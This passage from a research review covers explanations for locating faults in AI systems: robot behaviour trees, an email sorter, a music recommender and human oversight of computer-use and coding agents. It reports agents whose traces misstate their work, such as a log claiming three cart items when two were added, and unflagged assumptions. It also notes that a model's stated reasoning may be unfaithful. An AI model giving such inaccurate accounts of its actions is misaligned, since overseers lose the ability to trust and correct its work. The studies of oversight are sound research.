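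The marks on the tree's nodes can also be wrong. Han and colleagues mention that the robot's sensors sometimes confuse two gearbox parts of similar height, so it can pick up the wrong one without registering an error. If every node was marked as successful, the software would answer that nothing went wrong. A worker who saw the wrong part in the kit would know that something had, but the tree would not lead her to the fault.

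Han and colleagues tried their method on parts of the gearbox task and on a simulated taxi, but did not test it with users. They say a study with non-experts is still needed, partly to find out what questions people ask robots.

### Before the failure or after it

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing reasons by adding nodes called *assumption checkers* to the tree. Each one monitors something the robot relies on, such as the screw still being where the camera detected it. If the assumption stops being true, the robot can explain the problem before it tries an action that would fail.

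The team filmed a robot picking up a screw and placing it in a caddy (a tray for the kit). They arranged three problems: the screw bin was empty, someone moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or the caddy was out of reach. For each problem, they filmed three versions of the robot:

- The basic version announced only that it could not complete its task.
- The reactive version waited until an action failed, then named the failed subgoal and the failed action, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw".
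- The proactive version stated which assumption was wrong and which subgoal it would therefore be unable to complete.

The researchers analysed answers from 186 people recruited online, after excluding 37 who failed attention checks. Only 55 of the 186 considered themselves experienced with robots. Each person watched three videos that together covered every version and every problem, and chose the cause of each failure from a list.

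| Problem | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| All three | 39% | 45% | 73% |

The reactive message did little better than no explanation, and for the empty bin it misled many people. Fifty-two per cent of those who heard it wrongly answered that the robot could not detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard the basic message. The reactive message was true, because the robot had failed to detect a screw. But it described the failed action without giving the reason, and people blamed the robot's vision. In a factory, they might have called a technician to check the camera when they only needed to refill the bin.

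Participants rated their confidence in their answers at 5.7 out of 7 on average after the reactive message, although fewer than half of those answers were right. Average confidence was 5.2 after the basic message and 6.0 after the proactive one. Trust was also lowest for the basic version (3.7), followed by the reactive (4.1) and the proactive (4.5). Participants rated the proactive version as more intelligent and its timing as more appropriate, and 127 of the 186 preferred its explanation.

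The proactive message came earlier and also contained the reason, so these results don't show that early explanations are better than late ones. The reason probably accounts for most of the improvement in diagnosis, since hearing "the caddy is too far away" a few seconds sooner would not make it easier to understand. Researchers could separate the effects of timing and content by playing the same sentence before the failure for some people and after it for others. An early warning could still save time or prevent damage, but participants only watched videos, so the study could not measure this. Some participants thought a robot should try to solve a problem itself before reporting it.

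### Choosing what to explain

A home robot may have separate software modules for planning, navigation and speech, and its user won't know which one to ask about. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026), a system for such robots, gives each module its own explainer and selects which one should answer. If part of the last plan failed, it uses the explainer for that part, and if the plan was invalid, it uses the planner's explainer. Otherwise, a language model selects the explainer based on the user's question.

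The team created 20 situations with a real robot in a studio apartment, such as an obstacle in its path or a person who refused to help. By varying the tasks and the questions, they collected 180 explanations from HEXAR and 180 from each of two alternatives. One gave all the robot's logs to a single language model, and the other ran every explainer and had a language model merge the answers.

| Method | Named the root cause | Included something false | Average time |
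|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 1.7 seconds |
| Single language model | 73% | 28% | 7.9 seconds |
| All explainers merged | 92% | 32% | 10.1 seconds |

In one situation, the robot could not move by itself because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave that reason. The merged explanation gave it too, but falsely added that the robot's plan was wrong. A user who read the merged version would also have had a nonexistent fault to investigate.

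HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases, but each situation had only one relevant module. If the planner sent the robot to the wrong room and a closed door then stopped it, HEXAR's rule would select the navigation explainer, because navigation is what failed. The user would learn about the door but not the planner's mistake. Three of the paper's authors judged the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one, and no end users took part.

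Once a system has found the right part of the robot, it still has to find a reason there. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, do this by asking what would have changed the robot's decision. Their example is a robot that runs memory exercises. A caregiver asks why it ended an exercise instead of repeating the sequence for the user. The software records the state of the tree and its surroundings as the robot works, and has a model of how each part affects the others. It searches for an answer in four stages:

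1. It restores the conditions at the moment of the decision.
2. It changes one earlier value and recalculates everything that depends on it.
3. If the robot would then have repeated the sequence, it offers that value as a reason.
4. If no single change is enough, it tries two at once, then more, up to a set limit.

In this example, the caregiver learns from the explanation that the robot measured the user's frustration at 0.8 and would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. She can question the measurement if the user seemed calm, or the 0.7 threshold if he was frustrated but would still have wanted another try.

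The search grows quickly when single changes are not enough. With 20 variables that could each take four other values, there are 80 single changes to test but 3,040 pairs. Developers also have to specify which information each action or check uses and changes. Love, Andriella and Alenyà demonstrate that the method correctly explains a wide range of behaviour trees, but a caregiver given a correct explanation might still not find the fault.

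A language model could answer the same question from a description of the tree, but they point out that its answer isn't guaranteed to match the tree's reasoning. They also cite a later user study by LeMasurier's group, in which people found language-model explanations harder to understand and less trustworthy than explanations built from fixed templates.

The caregiver named the alternative she had expected in her question, and a system can use that alternative to shorten its answer. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for agents that choose actions according to their beliefs, goals and preferences. These agents make decisions using a *goal-plan tree*, in which the agent must carry out every branch below some goals and choose one branch below others.

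In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the office is an option only if the colleague, Ann, is there. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to why it fetched its own card contains six reasons, including that Ann was out and that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the method drops the reasons that apply to both options, which leaves two: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

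This saves reading, but it can also hide a fault. Suppose Ann was in her office all along and the agent wrongly believed she was out. The two-reason answer doesn't mention Ann, because whether she was out has nothing to do with the choice between cards. The user would find the false belief only by asking why the agent hadn't gone to the office, so the user needs some idea of where the agent went wrong before asking the right question.

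Winikoff tested these explanations on people, but did not ask them to find faults. After he removed careless or inconsistent responses, 104 people remained. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive ones or none. When asked to choose between the two kinds, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the others. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to throwing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know.

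People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full explanations. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. He treats both systems as trustworthy, so he counts more trust as a good result. If the agent had been wrong about Ann, a user who doubted it would have had more reason to keep asking.

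## How the truth and completeness of explanations affect users

For *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) built an email program that learned from filed messages where new ones belonged. Users could ask why it had chosen a folder and, if they doubted the answer, change it. The researchers wanted the answers to be truthful and complete because they thought that hiding part of its logic would make the program harder to debug.

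### Asking an email sorter why

The idea came from the Whyline, but a Whyline answer leads to code that someone wrote, and a learned sorter has no such code. Instead, it has a number for every combination of word and folder, which is the probability that a message in that folder contains that word. The program used a method called naive Bayes, which multiplies these numbers:

P(folder | words) ∝ P(folder) × P(word 1 | folder) × P(word 2 | folder) × …

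The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the message does not contain a word, the method uses one minus that word's probability. The message goes to the folder with the highest result.

Users could choose from nine questions, such as why a message would not go to the Systems folder. The answer to that question showed two bars for each word, one for the folder the program had chosen and one for Systems. Each bar's height, on a scale from "forbidden" to "required", showed the word's probability in that folder. When a user dragged a bar, the program recalculated its predictions for the whole inbox and highlighted in red every message whose predicted folder had changed.

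In the researchers' example, the program is about to put a message about computer systems in the Resumes folder. The user sees that the program considers "please" equally important to both folders. She rarely sees the word in Systems messages, so she lowers the word's bar for that folder. Suppose the probability of a message containing "please" was 0.4 for both folders and she lowers it to 0.1 for Systems. If this message does not contain the word, the odds of Systems against Resumes rise by half (0.9/0.6). If it does, the odds fall to a quarter of what they were (0.1/0.4), so her change makes the message even less likely to reach the right folder, even if she is right about the word.

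Twenty-two students with no background in computer science tried the program in pairs, so that they would explain their thinking to each other. Each pair had 40 minutes to sort 50 messages from the energy company Enron into five folders and to improve the program's predictions as they went. The researchers counted *barriers*, moments when a pair did not know how to proceed or did not understand what the program had done. The pairs encountered an average of 29 barriers per session, although they filed only 16 messages.

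The most common problem, at 40% of all barriers, was choosing which word or message to correct. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" and rejected each because it could just as well belong in another folder. Students usually understood what the bars meant and how to move them, but the messages contained about 6,000 different words, all on one level, so there was nothing to drill down through. Many combinations of changes would have moved a message to the right folder, so there was also no single wrong word to find. Of the students' requests for information, 42% were for specific advice, such as which word to change and by how much.

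Another 28% of barriers concerned how a change affected other predictions. Once a folder held many more messages than the others, the program tended to send most of the inbox there, and a few corrections could misfile dozens of messages. One student asked why everything was going to the Personal folder. Users who judge a correction by its results could therefore abandon a correct diagnosis.

Kulesza and colleagues suggest showing only the words that best predict a folder, which would reduce thousands of words to a few hundred. However, this could hide a rare word that should have decided where a message went, and it conflicts with their aim of showing all the program's logic.

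We can't tell from the study how many faults the students found or fixed, because they did not know the people who had written the emails and could reasonably disagree with the original owners about where a message belonged. The students' median rating of their own success was three out of five.

### Varying soundness and completeness separately

The email program's explanations included everything, and people were unsure where to look. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) tested whether simpler explanations would work better, using a program that recommended music. Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, each named five artists they wanted to hear. The program searched the records of 200,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm for the 15 with the most similar tastes, and chose 20 artists those people played. It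 then picked songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, each checking features such as tempo and loudness.

The researchers gave participants explanations on paper, varying soundness (how truthful they were) and completeness (how much they covered):

| Group | Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Program's certainty | Chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
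| Medium on both | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | A rule about one feature, trained to imitate the 100 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Participants listened to up to eight songs and said after each one why they thought the program had recommended it. At the end they answered a questionnaire. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

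Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness in explanations. Three of the four highest scores came from the group given sound and complete explanations, and only people in that group correctly described how the program chose songs. The group given complete but unsound explanations had the second-best average, and the other two groups did worst. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to work best and the full ones to overwhelm people.

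That conclusion rests on groups of four or five people. Soundness also seems to have mattered, because the group that saw sound, complete explanations did better than the group that saw equally complete but unsound ones. No group saw explanations that were both unsound and incomplete, so the study can't show whether soundness matters when an explanation leaves a lot out.

The sound explanations required more attention. People who received them consulted the song sheets for an average of 7.6 songs, compared with 6.3 in the unsound group, and went back to earlier sheets more often. They also expressed about twice as many doubts and unanswered questions as the others. The researchers suspect that the complicated song sheets distracted people from the chart of the whole process. People with sound explanations viewed that chart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 in the unsound group. But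 half of the people with sound explanations had no chart. If the average includes them, those with a chart viewed it about 1.6 times, and there is no sign of distraction.

Participants with the most complete explanations were the most likely to think that learning about the program was worth the effort. However, every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of what it did use.

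The three lowest trust ratings came from the group whose explanations were complete but unsound. One member could not understand why the sheet kept citing loudness and ignored everything else. People in this group were right to doubt the reasons, but they also thought the explanations left out important information, although theirs covered as much as anyone's. This distrust could protect users from a false reason, but it could also make them ignore the true part of an explanation where the fault appears.

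The study measured participants' understanding and did not require them to find faults. A person can understand how a program works without noticing which part of it has gone wrong.

### A missing part and an invented part

Suppose a listener asks the music program for quiet music and gets a loud punk song. The cause is one of her 15 "similar listeners", whose family shares the account, including a teenager who loves punk. If the explanation shows only five of the 15 and leaves this one out, she checks the five, finds their tastes close to hers and rules out the matching step. She may then blame the step that picks songs, which worked properly. With a note that ten more listeners were hidden, she would at least know that she had not finished checking.

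Now suppose the matching was fine and the fault lies in how the decision trees use tempo, but the explanation gives the song's loudness as the reason the program chose it. She reports a fault in the loudness rule, and a developer who looks for that rule will not find it. She can't easily detect the false reason by checking it against the recommendations, because a rule trained to imitate the program will often pick the same songs.

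The missing listener hides a fault, which lowers recall. The invented rule leads the user to make a false report, which lowers precision. It can also lower recall if she stops searching once she has an answer.

### Seeing errors early or late

An explanation can also truthfully show that a program has made a mistake. In explanatory interactive learning, a program shows what led to its decision, such as the part of a photograph it relied on. The user corrects this if necessary, and the program learns from the correction. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested whether seeing most of the errors early or late makes people's corrections worse. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who first saw a program succeed relied on it too much, while people who first saw it fail underestimated it.

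In the first of two experiments, 359 people recruited online each looked at 40 blurred photographs of faces. A blue box marked the area that had supposedly led a program to detect a face, although no such program existed. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The box was correct in 60% of the photographs, but the errors came at different times:

- In the improving group, 40% of the boxes were correct in the first half and 80% in the second.
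- In the worsening group, this order was reversed.
- In the constant group, 60% were correct in both halves.

The researchers scored each answer by how much of the true face area the participant's box covered. All three groups averaged about 0.76. Confirming every box would have given an average of 0.65, so the corrections helped overall. Participants raised the average score of the wrong boxes from 0.125 to 0.69, but they also moved some correct boxes, which lowered the average score of the correct boxes from 1 to 0.80. Moving a correct box is like reporting a fault where there is none, and most of the drop came from photographs where the face was hard to see.

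The order of errors had a small effect on agreement, which the researchers measured by how much of the program's box the participant's box still covered. When the face was hard to see and the program's box was wrong, agreement averaged 0.19 in the improving group and 0.24 in the other two. People who saw many errors early were slightly less inclined to accept later ones. They rated the program's accuracy and trustworthiness no differently from the other groups, so they may not have noticed the change in their behaviour.

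In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and were told that the program had been updated in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. In the second, 60% were correct for everyone. The groups did not differ in how much they agreed with the program in the second session, and all three had an average accuracy of 0.78. On wrong boxes, people who had started with the worst program scored slightly lower (0.68) than those who had started with the best (0.70). Pesenti and colleagues conclude that the order of errors is not a serious problem for this kind of debugging.

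This is reassuring for simple corrections, but the task removed most of the difficulty of fault localisation, because everyone knows what a face looks like and the box was the only part to check. Someone searching a long explanation might stop opening branches after a run of correct ones, and these experiments could not detect that.

### Debugging as training

Some researchers hoped that practice at finding errors would teach people when to rely on an AI system. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested this at Delft University of Technology with 234 people recruited online. Participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed there. They gave an answer, saw the AI system's advice with ten words highlighted as reasons, and gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews this way, went through eight more as an exercise, and then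 judged another ten. The advice was right for eight reviews in each set of ten, but participants did not know this.

Three groups used the eight exercises to practise debugging. They corrected the colours of the highlighted words, which showed how strongly each word pointed to a genuine or a fake review, and said whether the advice was right. The program then showed them what they had missed, for example that "hotel" should have been neutral. These three groups differed only in whether they saw the system's good advice first, its bad advice first or a random mixture. A fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

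The researchers expected the practice to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Instead, the averages for the groups that practised debugging fell:

| Measure | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong | 64% | 61% |

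Of these three changes, only the fall in correct answers was statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that people underestimated the system after seeing its weaknesses early in the practice, and that overconfidence in their own ability made this worse. Participants did underestimate the system, thinking on average that it had been right about six times out of ten and that their own final answers had been right slightly more often.

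However, participants had already underestimated the system before the practice, and their estimates barely changed afterwards. The clearest drop, from 6.0 to 5.6, was in the group that saw bad advice first, but the evidence for it is weak. The exercises may also have taught people to trust the system too little, because half of the advice in them was wrong, compared with a fifth in the main tasks.

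The practice may not have caused the decline, since the four groups, including the one that had no debugging practice, did not differ significantly. The sessions took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30, so some people may simply have been tired.

Another weakness of the exercise was that it could not teach participants to tell a fault in the system from an unsound explanation of it. The highlights came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. The researchers decided the correct colours by hand, according to Bharos's (2022) master's thesis on the same experiment, also titled *To Err Is AI!*. If "hotel" had the wrong colour, the system might have relied on the word, or LIME might have misdescribed the system, but participants got the same feedback either way.

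### The format people prefer

Two explanations can be equally sound and complete but differ in how easily people can use them. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) presented the same rules of a simulated self-driving car in four ways: as a decision tree, as a paragraph of text, as simplified text with indented lines, and as a short program. Each participant saw only one version.

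The 231 participants came from Mechanical Turk, and only 46 reported any experience with computer science. They watched the car on a three-lane motorway and predicted what it would do next in four scenes. They then made the predictions again with the explanation and rated how useful and easy to use it was.

People who had the tree correctly answered an estimated 1.1 more questions out of four than people who had the plain text, and 1.3 more than people who had the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. They also rated the program as harder to use than the other three formats, and one person said that it made them "second guess" their first answer. A designer who chose a format based on users' preferences would therefore have picked one that helped them less.

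The tree's advantage may be smaller for many end users, because text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience. Participants also had only about 20 minutes with the explanation and might have come to like the tree with more practice.

Prediction is closer to fault finding than a rating is, but a user may correctly predict that the car will change lanes too late without knowing which rule is responsible. The tree should also help her find that rule, because she can follow the car's decision through three conditions and check each one, whereas in a paragraph she first has to find the sentences that apply. Tambwekar and Gombolay did not test this.

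### From better explanations to more faults found

None of these studies varied the soundness or completeness of an explanation and counted how many known faults users located correctly. Some of the earlier experiments came closer. The students in Dodge's study based more bug reports on the explanation when they could see the full search tree, which suggests that completeness helps, but the study had no list of known faults to check the reports against. Das and colleagues' fuller messages helped people diagnose a robot's failure, but largely because the messages included the diagnosis.

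The case for soundness is less straightforward. A false reason can make a user look for the fault in the wrong place, as in the loudness example. But more than half of the people who saw Olson and colleagues' altered images worked out that the Space Invaders agent could not see its ship. Huber and colleagues later found that most images made this way did not change the agent's decision as they were meant to, but the images still correctly showed that the agent ignored the ship. How much harm a falsehood does may therefore depend on whether it concerns the faulty part of the agent's reasoning.

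Researchers could test whether the location of a defect in an explanation matters by planting the same faults in one agent and changing only its explanation. Some users would see a full and truthful version. For others, the researchers would remove or falsify either the part that contained a fault or an unrelated part. If location matters, removing the part with the fault should lower recall much more than removing an unrelated part. Falsifying an unrelated part might leave recall unchanged but lower precision, because users would report the invented error as well as the real ones.

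## Checking what a computer-use agent did

A computer-use agent operates a web browser or other software on a person's behalf, clicking links, filling in forms and reading pages. When it finishes, the user gets a result and a trace of how the agent reached it. The trace is often too long to read in full, and parts of it may be missing or untrue.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind, which Microsoft released as open-source software for research. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people could check that agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already had some experience with AI agents. People without that experience might find the trace harder to check.

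### What the trace contains

The user types a request, and Magentic-UI writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. She can edit the plan, and the agent does not start until she accepts it. While it works, one half of the screen shows the browser and the other half shows the text of the trace. The trace has four parts:

- the plan, with a heading for each step
- the actions the agent took in each step, with a short description of each
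- a summary of each step, which the user sees when the list of actions is closed
- screenshots of the browser, which the software takes at regular intervals

The user can drill down from the final answer to a step, then to an action, and then to a screenshot of the web page, which opens from an icon beside the action. She can read the page for herself, whereas at the bottom of a game agent's search tree she would find a prediction.

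However, most of what she opens will not help her. *HANSEL* (2026) reports a manual review of 96 web-agent runs. The average run had about 12 steps, only three of which contained evidence for checking the answer.

### Three errands

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, as they might at work. They could edit its plans, take over the browser or try again. The researchers then checked the results, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

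| Task | Wrong results | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | An extra item was missing from the cart |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetiser recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find |

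These are failures by the person and the agent together, so they do not show what share of the agent's errors people missed.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the request. The log recorded that the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Reading the log more closely would probably not have helped, because the log itself was wrong. The participant needed to count the items in the browser cart. Even that would have revealed only the failure, not its cause. The agent might have missed a button, or the website might have rejected the item, and the log could not show which because it recorded a success.

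The aquarium task failed for a different reason. The agent estimated the price of a child's ticket in six of the 12 attempts. If it guessed $25 for a ticket that costs $20, it would overstate the family's savings over four visits by $20, even with correct arithmetic. Three of those participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right answer. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as the average price or the weekend price. Washington state residents pay less, but only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

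To find an assumption like this, a user has to think of a question the agent never raised, because checking whether each recorded step is correct won't reveal the assumption. Similarly, a game player has to think of a move the agent pruned.

Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only when something seemed wrong. One started with the summary and said, "I can click into it if I see signs of inaccuracy". This kind of drilling down starts only if the failure is visible. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Nine of the 12 participants complained that parts of the trace were too long, repetitive or hard to interpret. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that someone who follows an agent too closely becomes "more of a maintainer of AI" than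 a person who benefits from it.

Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes but didn't consider this a failure, calling it "probably good enough".

### Three shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways to condense the trace. They made each display by hand for tasks that the agent had already finished:

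- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes did not want to bring guests.

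Users could also open screenshots from the flowchart and the specification, and the full trace was available with all three displays. Twelve employees took part, eight of whom had been in the first study. With each display, they judged three answers, two wrong and one right. They could also reply that they did not have enough information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

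| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, so only six judgements separate the best display from the worst. Each display also had its own tasks, and the flowchart may have had harder ones. The figures count people who doubted a wrong answer, whether or not they could locate the error.

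On average, participants liked the specification most and the original trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would support checking, the original trace came first because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

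Suppose a user asks which of six hikes has the best reviews, and the agent picks the wrong one because it misreads a rating of 4.8 as 4.3. The flowchart shows that the agent found the hikes, opened the reviews for each, compared the ratings and chose the highest. The user would have done the same, so she accepts the answer. The flowchart would look identical if the agent had read every rating correctly, so she can use it to judge the plan but not to find the mistake the agent made in carrying it out.

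This user has judged only a description of each step, whereas someone using algorithmic debugging judges the step's result. To find the fault, she would have to open the reviews and compare their ratings with the ones the agent used.

Seeing the agent's process is more useful when its plan is wrong. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had children. Another thought the flowchart could reveal an error only if one of its steps rested on a wrong assumption.

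Evidence could be falsely reassuring too. Some people accepted wrong answers because highlighted screenshots covered every requirement they thought of, and some opened only one of several screenshots for a claim. One participant observed that citations direct users to the sources the agent followed, so users don't learn whether other sources disagree. A similar problem arose in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), where people supervised agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. They focused on interpreting the agent's behaviour instead of evaluating the page, which made the tricks easier to miss.

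Participants needed to see the agent's process to make sense of the details, so hiding it did not solve the problem. They went back to the original trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citation display. Several asked for an overview from which they could drill down, and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

### A checklist linked to the trace

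For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and put the full trace beside it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The agent's assumptions appeared in a separate list. Clicking an icon beside a requirement or an assumption highlighted the relevant text and screenshot, and a separate link opened the web page itself.

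Twelve employees who had not been in the earlier studies each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 41 seconds less on average with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction.

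| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy came from two more correct judgements out of 48, 37 instead of 35. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the two extra correct judgements were on right answers that people using the original trace had rejected by mistake. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they did not find more of them.

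The change in confidence could matter more, because a user who feels unsure may look again. With the original trace, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.0) than when it was wrong (3.6). With the new interface, they were almost equally confident in both cases (4.7 and 4.8), so their confidence no longer indicated whether the answer was wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. They based the ticks on what the agent claimed in its trace, even when the claim was false. In the pizza order, a requirement to put three items in the cart would have had a green tick.

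### What twelve people can show

A sample of 12 is better for discovering a problem than for measuring how common it is. If a plausible process would mislead one user in five, there is a 93% chance that it would mislead at least one of 12 participants. The studies are therefore good evidence that people can overlook unstated assumptions and trust a plausible process, but not of how often users in general do so, especially as every participant worked in the technology industry.

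The comparisons between interfaces are less certain. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have helped people find errors faster. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study does not rule out a difference in accuracy. If the true rates were 73% and 77%, researchers would need about 1,700 independent judgements with each interface for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

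The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and the researchers made several other comparisons, any of which might have produced a large effect by chance. The interval is also based on 22 missed errors, which the calculation treats as independent even though some must have come from the same people. The result justifies a larger test but doesn't prove that checklists make people overconfident.

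In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of a similar task, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming supervised a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants failed to resolve 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

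People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had resolved a defect. Sixteen participants resolved one hidden defect and missed another, and they rated themselves almost one point more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they succeeded. They also spent longer on the defects they resolved, although they probably spent some of that time making the repair.

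A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent had openly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. These participants could also read and run the code, which many end users can't. Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare displays, so we can't tell from their study whether a checklist raises confidence.

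### Locating an inserted error

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested displays on a larger group and asked people to locate each error. It analysed results from 125 undergraduates, who checked a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem gives the number of six-inch tiles along each side of a bathroom and asks for the area in square feet. A solution might multiply correctly but convert 60 inches to six feet instead of five.

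Each student saw ten solutions, usually with four to seven steps. Nine contained an inserted error, each of a different type, and one was correct. The students judged each solution and, if they thought it was wrong, identified the faulty step. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

| Display | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
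| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text, one highlighted step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph of the steps and values | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were significantly better at judging solutions and finding the faulty step with each interactive display than with plain text. No two displays differed significantly in how long students took.

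The figures for correct judgements need care because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all of them without reading would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Locating the faulty step is a better measure, because students could not do that by rejecting everything. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall statistical test result for judgements, location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake. Their separate comparisons with plain text differ across the three measures and are better evidence.

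Unlike plain text, the interactive displays also kept the problem in view, summarised its numbers and gave each variable its own colour. Any of these features could have helped as much as the ability to move through the steps.

This is more direct evidence that a display can help people locate faults, but the task was much easier than checking a browser agent. The students could recalculate every step from the numbers in front of them, while a user checking the aquarium prices would have to look outside the trace to find the right ones. The inserted errors were also always in the written solution, whereas an agent's fault may not appear in its written reasoning.

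### Reasons that the agent writes itself

The game agent used the numbers in its search tree to choose a move, but a language model's stated reasons are text it generates, just like its answer. If an agent writes that it chose a website because the prices were current, that may be what led to the choice, or it may only be a plausible explanation. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, but nobody has a complete, readable record of a language model's computation to check its reasons against.

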